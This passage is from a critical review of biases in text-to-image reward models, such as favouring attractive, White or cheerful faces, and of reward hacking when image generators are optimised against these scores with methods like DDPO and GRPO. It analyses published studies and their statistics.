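Editing has an advantage over regression because the picture before the edit serves as its own control. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) ran the largest such test of reward models in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They edited 100 celebrity portraits with a network that can strengthen or weaken one attribute of a face at a time. Applying 40 attributes at four random strengths to each portrait produced 16,000 pictures.

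Seven models then scored every picture using the caption "a photo of a face". Five were models already described or their later versions, and the other two were MPS, another model of human preferences, and plain CLIP. The table shows how strongly each model's scores correlated with the strength of the edit.

| Scorer | Making the face more attractive | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
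| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION predictor | Not in the top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in the top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

A correlation of 0.68 means that the strength of the edit accounts for 46% of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores for those pictures. The correlation measures how consistently the score rises, not how much. The editing network may change some attributes more visibly than others at the same nominal strength, so the ranking of the attributes is less certain than the overall pattern.

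Mannering and colleagues treat the LAION predictor and CLIP as controls not trained on human preferences. That is true of CLIP but misleading for the LAION predictor, which learned from people's ratings of how much they liked pictures. CLIP is the more useful comparison because several of the preference models began as copies of it. CLIP's scores fell when an edit added makeup or lipstick and rose when one made the face more masculine, so the preference for attractive faces probably comes from the human labels rather than the encoder.

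Blurriness, one of the 40 attributes, did not reach the top five for any scorer. If the scores measured only perceptual fluency, it should have been near the top. But only 0.38% of the portraits in the celebrity collection are labeled "blurry", so the editing network may not have learned to blur a face convincingly. Mannering and colleagues also warn that an attractiveness edit may change other things about the picture. It might smooth the skin or soften the shadows, for example, which would make the face easier to process as well as more attractive. Anyone with the 16,000 pictures could check this by calculating contrast, symmetry and simplicity before and after each edit.

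Unedited photographs avoid that problem. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections of real faces, so attractiveness accounts for 12% of the variation in score. Across 50,000 faces from five generators, the correlations for four preference models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Attractiveness therefore matters in ordinary use, but most of the variation in score comes from something else.

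### Whether people pass the preference on

Mannering and colleagues tested whether the labels could be the source by asking 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated the faces for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

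When the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when they were supposed to judge image quality (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger for people ranking by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028 for the difference). This difference may explain why ImageReward favoured attractive faces least, since its annotators were told to judge images by their fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt. However, the participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

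Faces that people found more familiar did not rank significantly higher, although fluency theory predicts that they would. However, 47 participants are too few to rule out a small effect, and people may have found a celebrity's face familiar simply because they recognised the celebrity.

Preferences of this kind could distort public leaderboards, which rank image generators by having people choose between their pictures. Mannering and colleagues simulated one with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. When they matched less attractive real faces with more attractive AI-generated ones, the AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by about 12 points, which corresponds to winning 52%.

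The average gap in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first match and only 10 in the second, so the two matches are not symmetrical. The researchers also chose the faces to make the gap large. The simulation therefore shows that a generator could climb a leaderboard by making prettier faces, but it doesn't measure how much this has affected any real leaderboard.

### Race, gender and sexualised pictures

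In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at what else changes as the score goes up. A generator makes a picture from random noise, so changing the noise changes the picture. The researchers kept the generator fixed and adjusted the noise in 100 small steps, each in a direction that raised the score.

With PickScore as the target, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women. The prompts were ordinary ones, such as a full-body photo of a person holding a book.

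A second experiment began with pictures of people of a known race and gender and used prompts that included only their occupation. After optimisation with HPS, a CLIP-based classifier labelled 89.2% of the pictures of non-White people as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. Pictures of White people nearly always kept the label White.

The reward models themselves probably account for much of this change. The generator might instead produce White people by default, with any large change to the noise moving pictures back towards that default, but such a drift should not depend on whether the score is going up or down. When Abdel Magid and colleagues also adjusted the noise to lower the score, non-White people mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward some others came to look Black.

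The effect on gender depended on the model and the prompt. In the occupation experiment, ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men. When Mannering and colleagues used the same method with HPSv2.1 and prompts that asked only for a face, 61 of 300 faces changed from male to female and 3 changed from female to male. When they used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average predicted attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

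Abdel Magid and colleagues included a control reward that has learned nothing from people. It divides a greyscale version of the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does, and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then estimates the share of the 43 finest patterns that are present at more than a tiny strength. The supplement to *Bias at the End of the Score* gives the reward as:

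reward = 1 − share of fine patterns present

If 10 of the 43 fine patterns are present, the reward is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. Blurring the picture removes fine patterns and raises the reward, so this formula measures simplicity. But the main text describes the control as maximising fine detail, which is the opposite.

It matters whether the control rewards simplicity or fine detail, because bare skin has less fine detail than patterned clothing. Rewarding simplicity might therefore produce pictures of people wearing less, even if the reward doesn't favor nudity itself. If the control rewards simplicity and does not make pictures more sexual, simplicity can't explain what PickScore does. If it rewards fine detail, it barely tests that explanation. The paper's text does not report how much the control changed race or exposed skin. Even with a clear result, the control would test only one aspect of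 fluency, and Abdel Magid and colleagues caution that it may have its own visual biases.

They also scored sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, without optimising anything. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even when the prompt described someone as dishonest. The models tended to score men higher in jobs done mostly by men in the United States, and women higher in jobs done mostly by women. The only exceptions favoured men, whom the models often scored higher even in jobs where women are the majority.

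### Are attractive faces just typical faces?

Defenders of the fluency theory can reply that attractive faces are easy to process because they are typical. According to *Processing Bias*, the brain represents typical examples sparsely, so recognising them takes little effort. If so, a reward model that favours attractive faces may still be measuring how easy they are to process.

*Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* tests this reply with variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it. In the main experiments, the code for a face had 128 parts. The networks learned from collections of faces without any information about attractiveness. The evidence lower bound (ELBO), which the study equates with fluency, is high when the sum of two costs is low:

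−ELBO = distortion + rate

Distortion, the reconstruction term, is half the squared difference between the pixels of the original face and those of the rebuilt one. Rate, the divergence term, measures how far the face's code departs from what the network expects before it sees any face. Each part of the code has a mean m and a spread s, which the network expects to be 0 and 1, and it adds this amount to the rate:

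½ (m² + s² − ln s² − 1)

A part with m = 0 and s = 1 adds nothing to the code length. An unusual value, with m = 2 and s = 1, adds 2, and an ordinary value specified more precisely, with m = 0 and s = 0.5, adds about 0.32.

The researchers trained 12 networks on four collections and tested them on 597 standard portraits, each rated for attractiveness by about 25 people. They compared each face only with others of the same ethnicity and gender.

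| What predicted attractiveness | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Low total cost | 0.25 to 0.31 |
| Low distortion | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Low rate | 0.12 to 0.26 |
| Face shape close to the group's average | 0.27 |
| Code close to the group's average | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| A direction in the code, fitted to attractiveness ratings | 0.53 to 0.54 |

The first row supports the fluency reply, because networks given no information about attractiveness represented attractive faces more efficiently. But the total cost explains only about 6% to 10% of the variation in attractiveness, and distortion alone does about as well. The last row is only partly comparable, because the researchers used human ratings to find the direction, though they tested it on other faces. Adding both measures of typicality to that direction raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.57, so most of the code's ability to predict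 attractiveness did not come from closeness to the average.

Low distortion is also an ambiguous sign that an image is easy to process. These networks rebuild broad shading better than fine detail, so smooth skin tends to lower the distortion. *Processing Bias* raises a similar concern about earlier work on faces, that people may like smooth skin because it suggests youth and health rather than because it is easy to process.

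HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 on real faces, and the best networks' total cost correlated with attractiveness at about 0.31. If total cost measured fluency perfectly, and fluency were the only link between score and attractiveness, fluency would have to correlate with the score at roughly 0.35/0.31, or 1.13, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1.

However, the calculation combines different sets of faces, and the reliability problem applies here too. If only half of the variation in the measure of ease reflects true ease, true ease would correlate with attractiveness at about 0.44. It would then need to correlate with the score at only about 0.8, which is high but possible. So this measure of ease cannot account for the preference, but a better one might.

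A more direct test would compare HPSv3's scores for pairs of faces that have the same distortion and rate but differ in attractiveness. Such pairs should be easy to find, because distortion and rate correlate only weakly with attractiveness. If HPSv3 consistently scored the more attractive face higher, typicality as these networks measure it would not explain the difference. Experimenters should also check that people recognise both faces equally quickly, since the networks' measures may not capture everything that makes a face easy to process.

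For now, the variational account is most convincing for face shape. Measurements such as the distance between the eyes predicted attractiveness and the networks' total cost almost equally well, at 0.509 and 0.499. The scorers plausibly rate oval faces higher and chubby ones lower partly because of how typical their proportions are. The effect of youth is less clear because younger faces' smoother skin could affect scores for either of the reasons above.

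The account explains social impressions less well. People's ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness, happiness and femininity predicted attractiveness at 0.704 but predicted the networks' cost at only 0.262. Some of that gap may come from a halo effect, since the same people rated attractiveness and the other qualities.

It cannot explain the preferences for White faces or for one gender, because the researchers removed average differences between ethnic and gender groups before comparing faces. Typicality in a wider sense might explain some of these preferences. White faces could be more typical for a reward model trained mostly on pictures of White people, and a male firefighter may resemble most firefighters in the training data. But typicality does not explain why the models often scored men higher in jobs where women are the majority, or why PickScore favors undressed people, since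 most people in ordinary photographs are clothed.

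## Testing the score on deliberately unconventional pictures

Editing one attribute at a time shows what raises a score for a fixed prompt. A conflict test also changes the prompt, to request a picture that breaks the usual standards, such as a blurred or gloomy one. The reward model then scores two pictures, one that fits the request and a prettier one that ignores it. If the prettier picture scores higher, the model's learned preference has outweighed the request, and the differences between the two pictures give clues to what that preference is.

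Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, ran this test on six models of human preference.

### How the pairs were made

The researchers started with 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four of 12 dimensions taken from VisionReward, such as clarity, brightness, emotion and the prominence of the main object. VisionReward's instructions to raters describe what a bad picture looks like on each dimension. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, rewrote the caption as a prompt for a picture with those bad qualities. For example, "The motor bike is resting against the building" became a prompt for a dimly lit scene with the motorbike barely visible in a shadowy corner. An image generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the unconventional prompt.

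Generators don't always follow unusual prompts, so the second picture isn't always the better fit. The researchers therefore used Qwen3-VL to judge which picture in each pair fitted the unconventional prompt better, and removed ties. They checked these judgements against those of 18 people, who each rated 10 examples from a set of 40. With ties removed, Qwen3-VL matched the average human verdict 92.3% of the time. The researchers left out pictures that might upset the participants, so the check is weaker evidence for prompts for negative emotions.

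Some labels in *aas benchmark 2*, a published version of the data, are still wrong. One prompt asked for a distorted scene of a boy swinging a bat, and the generator returned a solid blue picture. The judge noted that nothing in the prompt was visible, yet the label marks the blue picture as the better fit. HPSv3 gave the blue picture −8.00 and the ordinary picture 12.47, which would count as a mistake under that label.

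### What the reward models chose

The table gives each model's accuracy and its AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model's scores favour the unconventional picture more strongly in a pair where it is the right answer than in a pair where it is the wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. BLIP-L and CLIP-L learned to match pictures with text and had no training on preferences.

| Model | Trained on preferences | Correct | AUC |
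|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS, first version | Yes | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% | 0.385 |

The accuracies are hard to read without knowing how often the unconventional picture was the right answer. Guo and colleagues also report each model's F1 score, which allows an estimate:

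F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

Here c is the share of all pairs in which the model correctly picked the unconventional picture, and e is the share it got wrong. For CLIP-L, F1 is 0.954 and e is 0.087, so c is about 0.90. The unconventional picture must therefore have been the correct choice in at least about 90% of pairs. A rule that always picked the unconventional picture would do about as well as CLIP-L and better than PickScore.

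So an accuracy of 85% does not prove that a model understood the prompts. HPSv3's result is also worse than it looks when compared with chance. The same formula gives HPSv3 a c of about 0.36, which means it picked the unconventional picture in only about 40% of the pairs where that was the right answer.

The split doesn't affect the AUC, but the AUC still relies on the few pairs in which the ordinary picture was right. If each caption supplied one pair, there were at most about 30 of these, so the gap between PickScore and the first HPS means little. The gap between BLIP-L and HPSv3 is too wide to dismiss for that reason. Given this split, BLIP-L's printed F1 score of 0.972 is inconsistent with its printed accuracy. If the F1 score is correct, BLIP-L's accuracy was about 95%, and the comparison changes little.

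### Preference or misunderstanding

CLIP-L and BLIP-L, which are older and simpler than the reward models, mostly gave the right answer on this test. Guo and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the reward models fail because they can't follow long, peculiar prompts. Several of the reward models started from CLIP or BLIP networks, so training on human choices seems to have made them worse at the task.

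This argument has two gaps. HPSv3 did worst, but it is based on a newer vision-language model, and the comparison doesn't include that model without preference training. Preference training might also have damaged the models' ability to process prompts, rather than giving them an aesthetic preference that outweighs the prompt.

The published data help with both problems because HPSv3 scored every picture twice, once with each prompt. These are its scores for the motorbike pictures:

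| Picture | With the original caption | With the unconventional prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.64 | 11.04 |
| Dimly lit | 0.73 | 9.08 |

Changing the prompt lowered the ordinary picture's score by 4.60 points and raised the dim picture's by 8.35, which cut the ordinary picture's lead from 14.91 points to 1.96. HPSv3's scores evidently reflected the request, but not strongly enough to put the dim picture ahead.

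The first 16 pairs in *aas benchmark 2* nearly all follow this pattern. In all 16, the requested picture scored higher with the prompt that asked for it than with the original caption. In 14, the ordinary picture still outscored the requested one under the unconventional prompt. A model that could no longer process prompts would not produce such consistent shifts, so a strong learned preference is the better explanation. Sixteen pairs from one generator are a small sample, though, and it would be easy to run the same calculation on all the pairs.

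### Blur, darkness and distortion

HPSv3 may score ordinary pictures higher than those that match the prompt because ordinary pictures are easier to process. Many of the prompts specify blur, noise, darkness or a main object too small to notice, all of which make a picture harder to see. A score based only on perceptual fluency, regardless of the prompt, would be higher for the ordinary picture in nearly every pair. The overall result therefore can't show that HPSv3 measures more than perceptual fluency.

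It does count against a taste for simplicity, which should favour many of the blurred and low-contrast pictures that HPSv3 marked down.

Breaking the results down by dimension would be more informative, and the data include the dimensions used in each prompt. One prompt described someone throwing a frisbee on a desolate field under a gray sky, in a scene that evokes loneliness and anxiety. It included no request for blur, noise or distortion, yet the ordinary picture scored 12.59 and the requested one 7.40. Gray skies tend to reduce contrast, so perceptual fluency could still explain the gap in this one pair. If the gap persisted across many gloomy pictures that matched their cheerful counterparts in contrast and clarity, perceptual fluency would not explain it.

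Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects such as painterly blur. On average, HPSv3 scored clean pictures that didn't fit the request 5.90 points higher than the photographs that did. If we ignore HPSv3's estimate of spread, the Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap into a predicted 99.7% chance that a person would choose the clean picture.

Using photographs answers the objection that HPSv3 may have given low scores to badly generated blur, rather than to blur itself. It doesn't separate fluency from other causes, though. Whether or not fluency affects its scores, HPSv3 had little chance to learn when people like blur, because Ma and colleagues removed low-scoring photographs before the annotators saw them.

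### Happy and angry faces

The emotion test comes closer to separating content from form. Guo and colleagues edited faces to show anger, fear or sadness, gave the reward models a prompt specifying the negative emotion, and recorded whether the negative face or the happy one scored higher.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
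| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. For one face, it gave the happy version 14.60, the sad one 12.80, the angry one 11.40 and the fearful one 10.60.

Perceptual fluency is a poor explanation for these results because two versions of the same face should be almost equally sharp, symmetrical and high in contrast. The results suggest that HPSv3 learned to reward cheerful content, which is evidence that its score also reflects content or typicality.

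Typicality is harder to exclude. People usually smile for photographs, so a portrait of a smiling face is closer to the average than one of a frightened face. If people also recognise a smile faster than they recognise fear, a broad version of the fluency theory could account for the preference for smiling portraits.

The editing may also have contributed. The researchers' poster describes one face "edited into three negative emotions", which suggests that the happy version was the original. Any damage from editing would then have lowered only the negative faces' scores. HPSv2 still scored the negative face higher more often than not, so the damage can't have decided most comparisons, but it might affect the scores of a model that is more sensitive to small flaws. Experimenters could avoid the problem by starting with a neutral face, editing in every emotion including happiness, and timing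 how quickly people recognise each one.

### Real paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, the same collection that Liu and Wagemans used. HPSv3 gave the paintings an average score of 5.86, compared with 12.1 for ordinary pictures by Nano Banana, a Google image generator. The generated pictures' scores had a standard deviation of 2.98, so the average painting was about two standard deviations below the average generated picture. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, even though the prompt specified Fauvism, the style that Matisse helped to found with this painting. One landscape in the collection scored −4.28.

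Low scores for paintings have many possible causes. Paintings may take more effort to make sense of than generated pictures of everyday scenes, in which case the low scores would fit a broad definition of fluency. HPSv3's training data may have included few paintings, or the model may treat brushwork and canvas texture as noise. Its raters may also have preferred polished digital pictures to paintings.

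The comparison is also weak because preference training mostly uses pairs of pictures made for the same prompt, which does little to determine how scores for different prompts compare. Changing only the prompt moved the ordinary motorbike picture's score by 4.60 points, about three-quarters the size of the 6.24-point gap between the paintings and the generated pictures.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that most of these models were trained on AI images and photographs, but argue that the low scores matter whatever their cause, because generators trained on the scores become less likely to produce those styles. This is a good argument about the effects of using the score, but it doesn't show what the score measures.

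Researchers could use the human ratings in LAPIS to check whether HPSv3 ranks the paintings in roughly the same order as people do. If it does, HPSv3 has learned something about taste in paintings, and its average score may be low only because this kind of picture is unfamiliar. If it doesn't, what it learned about taste in photographs and generated images does not carry over to paintings. Either way, researchers would still need to measure how easy the paintings are to process to find out how much of the ranking depends on fluency.

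### Pictures with more detail than the prompt

So far the low-scoring pictures have mostly been unclear, gloomy or unfamiliar. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue that reward models based on CLIP and BLIP also underrate pictures that are rich in detail. They had language models add details of style and setting to 800 short prompts, then used six generators to make pictures from both versions of each prompt. The table shows average scores for the pictures from one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

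| Scorer | Short prompt | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.356 | 0.334 |
| ImageReward | 1.038 | 0.955 |
| PickScore | 21.95 | 21.85 |
| LAION predictor | 6.40 | 6.70 |

For all six generators, the pictures from expanded prompts scored lower on the models that compare pictures with text, but 0.20 to 0.41 points higher on the LAION predictor, which does not take the prompt as input.

A taste for simplicity would explain the lower scores, but Ba and colleagues explain them by the way CLIP matches pictures with text. They approximate its score as:

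score ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the picture)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture shows all 4 and contains 5 more, so its score is 4/√(4 × 9), or about 0.67. A richer picture also shows all 4 but contains 12 more, so its score is 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.5. The extra detail lowers the score even though the picture shows everything the prompt asked for. The formula is only an analogy, since CLIP compares directions in its embedding space and doesn't count units of information. But it suggests why a model could give a detailed picture a lower score without preferring pictures that are easy to process.

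Their replacement, the image-contained-text (ICT) score, removes the penalty. They label the pictures in ordinary preference pairs by dividing each picture's CLIP similarity by a threshold and capping the result at 1. If the threshold were 0.30, a similarity of 0.24 would give a label of 0.8, while 0.30 and 0.36 would both give 1. The detailed pictures get a label of 1 automatically. A second network, HP, takes only the picture as input and learns to rank a detailed picture above one that a person had chosen, and the chosen picture above the rejected one. The combined score, ICT-HP, is the product of the two networks' outputs.

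The accuracy figures are less favourable to the new score than they first appear.

| Scorer | Chosen picture above rejected picture | Detailed picture above chosen picture |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| LAION predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ICT-HP | 66.4% | 100% |

Only the first column uses people's choices, and PickScore beats ICT-HP in that column. For the second column, Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed picture was better. They made all the detailed pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so a network could reach 100% by learning to recognise that generator's pictures, even though people rarely agree so completely about which picture is better.

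The second column also complicates the claim that existing models underrate detail. PickScore and HPSv2 scored the detailed picture higher in more than 70% of pairs, probably because a newer generator made the detailed pictures and older ones made many of the others. When the same generator made both, detail slightly lowered the scores. PickScore's drop of 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large corresponds to a 52–48 split under the Bradley-Terry formula, which better rendering can easily outweigh.

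The LAION predictor's higher scores don't show that people like detail, because the predictor was barely better than chance at predicting people's choices in this test. The expanded prompts also asked for things like cinematic finishing and high resolution, so the pictures may have been more polished as well as more detailed.

A small user study provides more direct evidence. Ba and colleagues trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to produce pictures with higher HP scores. Ten annotators compared its pictures with the original generator's on 300 prompts and preferred the new ones 70.9% of the time. The new pictures' JPEG files were about 7% larger on average, which suggests more detail, though the training had also changed colour and texture. This is evidence against the idea that people always prefer the simpler picture, but it doesn't contradict the fluency theory in general, because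 extra detail can make an object easier to recognise.

### The defence from majority taste

Defenders of the reward models could say that a default score should reflect what most people like, and most people like sharp, well-lit pictures. On this view, HPSv3's low accuracy in the conflict test shows that it is working as intended. Guo and colleagues discuss this defence, including the suggestion that their unconventional pictures contain technical flaws rather than artistic choices.

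They reply that clarity is the only one of their dimensions that could count as technical, and that photographers use even blur to suggest movement or emotion. They also argue that most people's preferences don't justify overriding a user who has explicitly asked for something else. Image editors let users blur photographs even though most people prefer sharp ones.

Their last reply is that a generator can follow unconventional requests without making worse pictures by default. They tested this by scoring each generator's pictures against the original captions with HPSv3. A large fall in score from the ordinary picture to the unconventional one means that the generator broke the usual standards when asked. Nano Banana's average fell from 12.1 to 2.7, so it could meet those standards by default and break them on request.

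Generators trained on preference scores usually changed less. The average fell by 3.2 points for Flux Dev but by only 1.1 for DanceFlux, a version trained to raise HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore reduced its fall from 5.2 to 2.8. Playground, which was tuned for aesthetics, was an exception. Its average fell by 4.2, compared with 4.0 for the related SDXL. Qwen3-VL also judged that, about 64% of the time, the picture DanceFlux made from the unconventional prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did.

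*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (2026), a workshop paper, objects to the defence for a different reason, which is that majority taste changes. According to the paper, a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. The example is a reason not to treat a low score as evidence of low artistic merit, though it isn't evidence of high merit either, since people also reject plenty of work that nobody admires later.

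These replies are stronger as criticism of how developers use the scores than as evidence about what the scores measure. The LAION predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so it can only give a default judgement. For models that do receive it, the defence assumes that most people would choose the prettier picture even when they knew what the user had asked for. The 18 participants in the validation study said which picture fitted the prompt, not which one they liked.

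Researchers could test the assumption by showing people the same pairs with the unconventional prompt and asking which picture they prefer. If most people chose the ordinary picture, HPSv3 would be predicting their preference correctly, and its only error in the conflict test would be misjudging which picture fits the request. If most chose the requested picture, HPSv3 would also be wrong about what most people like.

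## Optimising a generator against the score

A conflict test covers only the kinds of unconventional picture that researchers think to request. A more open-ended test is to train a generator to raise the score, then examine the pictures it makes. If the reward model measured only simplicity, for example, the pictures should lose detail as training continues. They might also show that the model measures something nobody had thought to test for.

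Because of reward hacking, the final pictures may show more about the reward model's errors than about how it scores ordinary pictures.

### The training loop

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 in this way. Their method, DDPO, repeats five steps:

1. The generator receives a prompt, such as the name of an animal, and starts from random noise.
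2. It removes the noise in 50 small steps. At each step, the network predicts a slightly cleaner picture, and the program draws the next picture at random from close to that prediction. The program can calculate how probable each draw was.
3. The reward model scores the finished picture.
4. The program subtracts the prompt's average score and divides by its standard deviation, so that each picture competes only with others for the same prompt.
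5. Training makes the draws behind above-average pictures more probable and the draws behind below-average pictures less probable.

Each round used 256 pictures. Training included no examples of good pictures, so the scores were its only guide to what to change.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a method that raised LAION scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Because the reward model is a neural network, DRaFT can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, then work backwards to find which changes to the generator would raise it. The paper also reports that the original DDPO code for this reward had a bug, and that a corrected run reached an average score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 pictures.

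Training on the LAION score improved DRaFT's pictures at first, but eventually the generator made nearly the same picture every time. For their main comparisons, Black and colleagues chose by eye the last version of each generator before it deteriorated. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) did the same when comparing its own method with DDPO and DRaFT. Published sample pictures can therefore make full optimisation look better than it is.

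### How group scoring magnifies small differences

Much recent work uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and each picture gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from it:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about how large the differences were.

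| Scores of three pictures | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.082 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.00082 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

The pictures in the second row have almost the same score, but training favours the third as strongly as it would if the gap were 100 times as large. This does little harm if the third picture really is slightly better. But if it scored 0.001 more because its colours were slightly more vivid, training pushes the generator hard towards vivid colour. The effect may grow during training, because the scores in a group move closer together as its pictures become more alike.

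Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and blame it for much of the reward hacking in GRPO. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with eight pictures per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but picture quality collapsed at around step 160 and the colours became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a reward model built on a vision-language model, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered within each group and its pictures went wrong sooner, which fits the explanation, but with only two reward models the difference could have other causes.

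Scores from other reward models did not reveal the problem with HPSv2. After training, the average PickScore had risen from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, and the LAION score from 6.13 to 6.20. But the pictures' score from Gemini 2.5 Pro for following their prompts fell from 61.30 to 58.77 out of 100, and their score for following a requested style fell from 83.90 to 75.20. Either Wang and colleagues evaluated a version from before the worst of the collapse, or the other reward models share HPSv2's bias towards vivid colour. If they share it, their higher scores are poor evidence that the pictures improved.

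### Replacing scores with win rates

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues compare every pair of pictures in a group and use each picture's win rate as its reward. A picture that beats five of the seven others gets 5/7, about 0.71. A second vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, makes the comparisons. They report that this version did not drift towards oversaturated or dark pictures, and that it scored 69.46 for following prompts.

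Using win rates does not remove the magnification, because GRPO normalises them too. If the three pictures in the earlier example have win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, their advantages are again −1.22, 0 and +1.22. A small but consistent bias towards vivid colour would still decide every comparison between otherwise equal pictures.

Win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score. If seven pictures score almost the same and the eighth scores far higher, the eighth picture's advantage is about 2.65 when calculated from scores but only 1.53 when calculated from win rates. Training on win rates would therefore push the generator less strongly towards a picture that scored highly for an unusual reason.

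To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. The pictures became much less dark, so the way training used the scores had contributed to the problem, and win rates seem to help with stability. But the score for following prompts rose only from 63.62 to 64.32. The other 5.14 points of improvement came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, so most of the gain in following prompts probably came from the better judge.

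### Different rewards, different pictures

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues compared several rewards on the same generator, the open model Janus-Pro. One was HPSv2, and another used the object detector Grounding DINO to check whether the picture contained the requested objects. A third was ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The researchers also combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

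Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but Hong and colleagues plotted the HPSv2 run only up to step 1,200 because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. The two studies used different generators and training settings, so this is not evidence that reward hacking began later in Janus-Pro than in FLUX.1-dev.

Training the generator against HPSv2 produced striking, oversaturated colours and vibrant backgrounds. It raised the HPSv2 and LAION scores but lowered measures of whether the right objects were in the right places. Training against Grounding DINO or ORM had nearly the opposite effect, producing simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. These matched the prompt better but scored lower for aesthetic quality. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO made training more stable, but the pictures still looked oversaturated.

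Every reward also produced distorted or duplicated objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, attributes distorted objects to rewards for matching the prompt and oversaturated colours to aesthetic rewards. But Hong and colleagues found distorted objects with HPSv2 too, so the problem is not limited to prompt-matching rewards.

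HPSv2 training also brought some improvements. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the realism and aesthetic quality of pictures from training runs with and without an additional reward that penalised visible errors.

| Generator and reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Janus-Pro, no extra training | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Smaller, HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Smaller, HPSv2 and error penalty | 0.58 | 0.55 |
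| Larger Janus-Pro, no extra training | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Larger, HPSv2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Larger, HPSv2 and error penalty | 0.66 | 0.58 |

HPSv2 training made the smaller generator's pictures more realistic but the larger generator's less realistic. The smaller generator may have had so much room to improve that it could raise the score by making better pictures. The error penalty improved realism in both cases but reduced aesthetic quality, perhaps because GPT-4o also gave higher aesthetic ratings to vivid colour.

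### Scores for pictures with distorted objects

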